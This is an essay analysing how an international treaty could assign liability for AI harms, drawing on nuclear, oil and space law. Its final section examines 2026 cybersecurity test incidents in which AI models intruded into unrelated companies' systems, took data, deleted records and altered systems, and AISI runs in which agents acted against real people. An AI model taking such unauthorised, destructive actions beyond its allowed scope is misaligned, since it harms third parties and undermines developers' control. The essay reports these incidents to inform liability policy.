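*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes on the ground that developing models that could cause them is "ultra-hazardous". Tsalidis, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues that neither victims nor deployers could absorb or insure losses of that size. The bill shows that strict liability has American supporters too, but it would build on state law, which kept the United States out of the oil regime.

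The Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only AI treaty governments have concluded. The United States signed it, but Russia and China have not. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems. States must ensure that affected people get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to an authority. The article doesn't set a liability standard or establish insurance or a fund, and it requires remedies only as far as a state's existing international obligations do. It would help someone refused a loan by a discriminatory program more than someone injured by a robot.

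### What counts as an incident?

An AI liability treaty would need a threshold for which incidents it covers. The nuclear and oil treaties hardly needed one, because they dealt with narrow categories such as reactors and tankers. A single AI model may write letters, steer a robot and schedule repairs at a power station on the same day. A treaty that covered everything the model did would replace much of national accident law, including rules that local courts can apply well enough to injuries such as a pedestrian's broken hip.

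Existing definitions of an AI incident vary widely. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of the law protecting fundamental rights. California's 2025 law on advanced models focuses on catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. Governments would find it hard to agree on fundamental rights, particularly if Chinese or Russian companies had to pay for what a European court considered a violation. They are more likely to agree on death, injury, property damage and disrupted infrastructure, since every tradition already compensates most of them.

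The traditions would also disagree about financial loss. Suppose a faulty payment agent takes €40 from each of two million people in 30 countries. The total is €80 million, but hardly anyone will sue over €40, and German tort law would rarely compensate those who did. The nuclear and oil treaties count a series of occurrences with "the same origin" as one incident. An AI treaty could use that phrase to add up small losses, if its members first agreed to cover them.

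Any threshold will also look arbitrary to the people just below it. If the fund starts paying at €100 million, victims of a €99 million accident will get nothing from it and can reasonably object. Setting one threshold for reporting and a much higher one for compensation would reduce this problem. Authorities would learn of the smaller accidents, and the victims of those accidents would keep their claims under national law.

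### Who pays first?

Victims claim compensation from the deployer under Vietnam's law and from the developer under the nuclear-style proposal. For large incidents, a better choice is whoever runs the model on computers they control, because they can switch it off. This is usually the developer for a cloud service, and whoever runs the copy for a model that anyone can download. Russian lawyers could treat this control as a form of possession under Article 1079.

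Channelling also protects everyone else from liability, which American and English lawyers would resist. In their systems, another party's insurance does not ordinarily protect a careless supplier from a negligence claim. French courts have also been reluctant to apply such protection. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, the Court of Cassation held the oil company Total liable in 2012. The treaty protects charterers unless they acted intentionally or recklessly, and the court found that Total had been reckless.

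A supplier that nobody can sue has less reason to be careful. The American nuclear rule avoids part of this problem, because victims claim from one insurer regardless of who is legally at fault. An AI treaty could do the same and let the insurer recover from careless suppliers. To join, Vietnam might need to relax its rule on recourse.

### Does anyone have to be at fault?

Strict liability may be less controversial in a treaty than in national AI legislation. China already makes an exception to its fault rule for nuclear plants. English judges refused to create strict liability for hazardous operations in general, but Parliament has imposed it on nuclear operators.

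The space convention's distinction between damage on the ground and damage in orbit would suit AI fairly well. A hospital whose computers fail because of somebody else's AI agent resembles a person on the ground and shouldn't have to prove fault. Two trading firms ruined by each other's agents are more like the owners of two satellites that collide, and should have to prove fault. Russian law already makes nearly the same distinction when vehicles collide. As the 2009 satellite collision suggests, the trading firms would need agreed rules of conduct, or neither could prove the other was at fault.

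Deliberate misuse is difficult because strict liability could make a developer pay for the harm from its customers' crimes, such as an attack planned with a chatbot. The oil treaties excuse the shipowner when somebody else intentionally caused all the damage, whereas the nuclear treaties excuse the operator for war but not for ordinary sabotage. The oil rule seems fairer to a developer whose safeguards were sound, as long as a fund pays the victims. The nuclear rule is better when someone steals the model, because only the developer could have guarded it.

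### Should there be a cap?

A treaty cap on liability would be familiar in Germany and China, where legislators often cap strict liability. The French road accident statute has no cap. In *Duke Power* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld a $560 million limit on liability for nuclear accidents, partly because Congress had promised to take further action if losses exceeded it.

A liability cap lets a developer ignore any harm above the cap. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing €100 billion of harm, the expected loss is €100 million a year. With a cap of €1 billion, the developer's expected cost is €1 million a year, and other people bear the remaining 99%. Supporters of caps answer that no developer could pay €100 billion anyway, which is true of a start-up but less obviously true of Google.

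Germany's nuclear law makes the operator's liability unlimited but requires financial security for only €2.5 billion, which is a better solution than a cap. Insurers get the definite sum they need, and a rich company still has its own money at stake. Developers will say that unlimited liability would drive them to countries outside the treaty. That concern is serious, but it is a much stronger argument for wide treaty membership than for a cap.

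### Who would insure it?

Compulsory insurance has support in several traditions, including in the CIS model law and Russia's experimental regimes, but insurers may be harder to persuade. In July 2026 they were increasingly interested in excluding AI risks from their policies, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). They also lack a long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums.

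American nuclear operators partly insure one another. After a serious accident at any plant, operators owe up to roughly $166 million for each of about 95 reactors. Together with ordinary insurance, this makes more than $16 billion available. Each operator therefore has a reason to worry about the others' safety. A pool of AI developers would have far fewer members. If eight of them each promised $1 billion, the pool would provide $8 billion, and a flaw common to all their models could affect every contributor at once.

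Enforcement would also be harder than at sea, where a port can turn away a tanker without an insurance certificate. A state could forbid cloud companies to run large uninsured models, but it couldn't easily stop someone from running a downloaded one on their own machines. Volunteers who publish open models will object that they can't buy insurance for strangers' use of their work. They wouldn't need to if the party running the model had to pay first, but victims would then depend on the fund whenever that party was untraceable or too poor to pay.

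### Who has to report, and what?

An AI treaty would need a duty to tell victims about incidents, because a company may never discover that a foreign AI agent has been in its systems. The older treaties could largely do without such a duty because victims could see damage such as oil on a Cornish beach for themselves.

China already requires network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, and common-law courts are good at making companies hand over documents once a lawsuit has begun. A treaty would ideally include both practices, so that information reaches officials and victims. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that secrecy at AI laboratories makes it hard to establish liability, and propose safety documentation that borrows from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. Governments of every tradition would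 insist on an exception for military secrets.

A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for accidents, because a developer that searches its records may find grounds for claims against itself. American oil law partly addresses this problem. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a polluter that fails to report a spill can lose the limit on its liability, according to the National Academies' *Oil in the Sea III* (2003). An AI treaty that caps liability could likewise remove the cap for companies that fail to report. A treaty without a cap would need fines, or a presumption against companies that kept no logs.

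The regime would also have to set a time limit for claims. Canada had one year to claim under the space convention, and the debris was easy to notice. Harm from AI may be harder to notice or trace, so the period should start when the victim learns of the harm and who caused it.

### One court or many?

If thousands of victims in 30 countries share a limited fund, one court has to divide it. Otherwise the victims whose courts act fastest could take all of it. The nuclear treaties give jurisdiction to the country where the accident happened, but an AI incident may not happen in any one country. Jurisdiction could instead go to the developer's home country, which is easy to identify and whose courts can seize the developer's assets. After Chernobyl, however, that rule would have required all farmers harmed abroad to sue in Soviet courts.

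Hearing claims in the courts where the damage occurred, as the oil treaties provide, would be fairer to victims. The fund could then adjust its payments once claims from all countries were in. American claimants would be reluctant to give up juries and punitive damages, and Russia's 2020 statute on sanctioned companies would be hard to reconcile with either choice. Moscow and Beijing might find an arbitral commission more acceptable if it were optional, but Canada's experience suggests that victims' compensation would then depend on what diplomats could negotiate.

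Whichever court decides a case, victims would benefit most from a clause requiring all members to enforce the court's judgment. Without a treaty, enforcement depends on each country's own rules.

### When should the state pay?

Under general international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own agencies. It is responsible for a private company's conduct only in limited cases, for example if it directed the company or failed to take reasonable care to stop it harming another country. In an arbitration that ended in 1941, Canada had to compensate the United States for damage from the fumes of a privately owned smelter near the border. A government that licensed a dangerous model and ignored warnings about it might be responsible on similar grounds, but the victims' government would have to prove the lack of care.

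The space convention removes that burden by making the state pay for damage caused by private launches as well as its own. This rule suited the Soviet Union, where the state ran the space programme, and it would be fairly natural in China for state-owned developers. It would be harder to win support for it in the United States, where taxpayers would be guaranteeing the liabilities of some of the world's richest companies.

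Governments often end up paying anyway. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, the plant's operator had to hold financial security of 120 billion yen. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much, and the company could pay it only with help from a state-backed body. A treaty could at least decide in advance which governments contribute and how much. Money from a levy on the industry, as in the oil fund, should be spent before public money. Oil companies contribute by the tonne of oil, and AI companies could contribute according to the computing power they use, though that is a crude measure of danger.

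### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

In 2026, AI models undergoing cybersecurity tests entered the systems of companies that had nothing to do with the tests. The incidents are useful cases for examining these choices because they crossed company boundaries, involved several possible defendants and caused losses that are hard to classify.

| Whose test | Reported consequences | How it became public |
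|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | Data taken and records deleted at one company; harmful software ran on 15 outside systems; intrusions at other organisations | Anthropic disclosed three in July and one in September |
| Google | Entry into three companies' systems in May; no information retrieved | Press report in September |
| Meta | Entry into one company's systems, which the model reportedly altered | Meta's statement in August |
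| OpenAI | Entry into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | OpenAI disclosed it in July |
| AISI, Britain's state AI testing body | Attempts to target real people and organisations; no resulting harm found | AISI's own report |

None of the published accounts mentions an injury or physical damage, so a treaty limited to such harm would not cover the incidents. The companies' losses are more like Canada's, the costs of finding out what had happened and cleaning up. Those costs should count as damage, but they would fall far below any sensible threshold for an international fund, so the companies would have to claim under national law. The treaty would give them only prompt notice, which in these cases might have helped them more than the money.

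Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. That was quick, but the earliest incident dated from April. The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light only in August. Anthropic then broadened its search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its September assessment. A rule that counted only the days after discovery would reward Anthropic's speed in July but would not address the months in which the incidents went undetected. Developers should also have a duty to monitor tests while they are running.

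*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google did not announce its incident because, according to its security engineering vice-president, "the model acted appropriately". The model apparently stopped after it detected that it was in the wrong systems. A reporting duty shouldn't depend on the developer's opinion of its model, because a company needs to check its systems after an intrusion even if nothing was taken.

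Irregular, a contractor, was involved in the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases. Claims Journal reports that Irregular told Reuters Meta's incident involved the "exact same" problem with the test environment as Anthropic's. If the treaty treats occurrences with "the same origin" as one incident, intrusions by two rival developers' models might count as one, with a single liability cap for both. The treaty should therefore count incidents separately for each party that has to pay.

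A rule that whoever runs the model pays first could apply to Irregular, which reportedly meant to keep Google's test on its own servers. But when a developer commissions a test, the developer should pay first and then recover the money from the contractor, because a testing firm may have little money and the developer chose to hand over a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic has said that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Although that is not an admission of liability, the same approach would make a good rule for compensating victims.

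The choice between fault-based and strict liability would matter considerably. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. Under a fault rule, lawyers could argue for years over what these accounts show about how careful the company was. They would also quote Anthropic's own list of precautions that might have prevented the incidents, such as checking for internet access beforehand. Under strict liability, a victim would need neither account, and a developer could publish a frank investigation without giving the victim's lawyer proof of negligence.

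Outsiders would still need the evidence to prevent a similar incident. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to its transcripts and staff. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. These steps depended on goodwill or the initiative of local officials, which a foreign victim could not count on.

AISI's *Incident Report* raises the question of state responsibility directly, because AISI, which ran the test, is part of the British government. It ran the test 122 times in July, and in 10 runs AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 actions AISI identified, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from an OpenAI model. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so it would be unfair to make Anthropic pay first in this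 case.

Suppose one of the attempts had succeeded and damaged a company in France. Under general international law, Britain would be responsible only if it had breached an obligation to France. The French government says that entering computer systems in France without permission can violate French sovereignty, and China takes a similar view. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that international law has no specific rule of this kind for cyber operations. Under a rule like the space convention's, France would only have to prove that the British test caused the damage.
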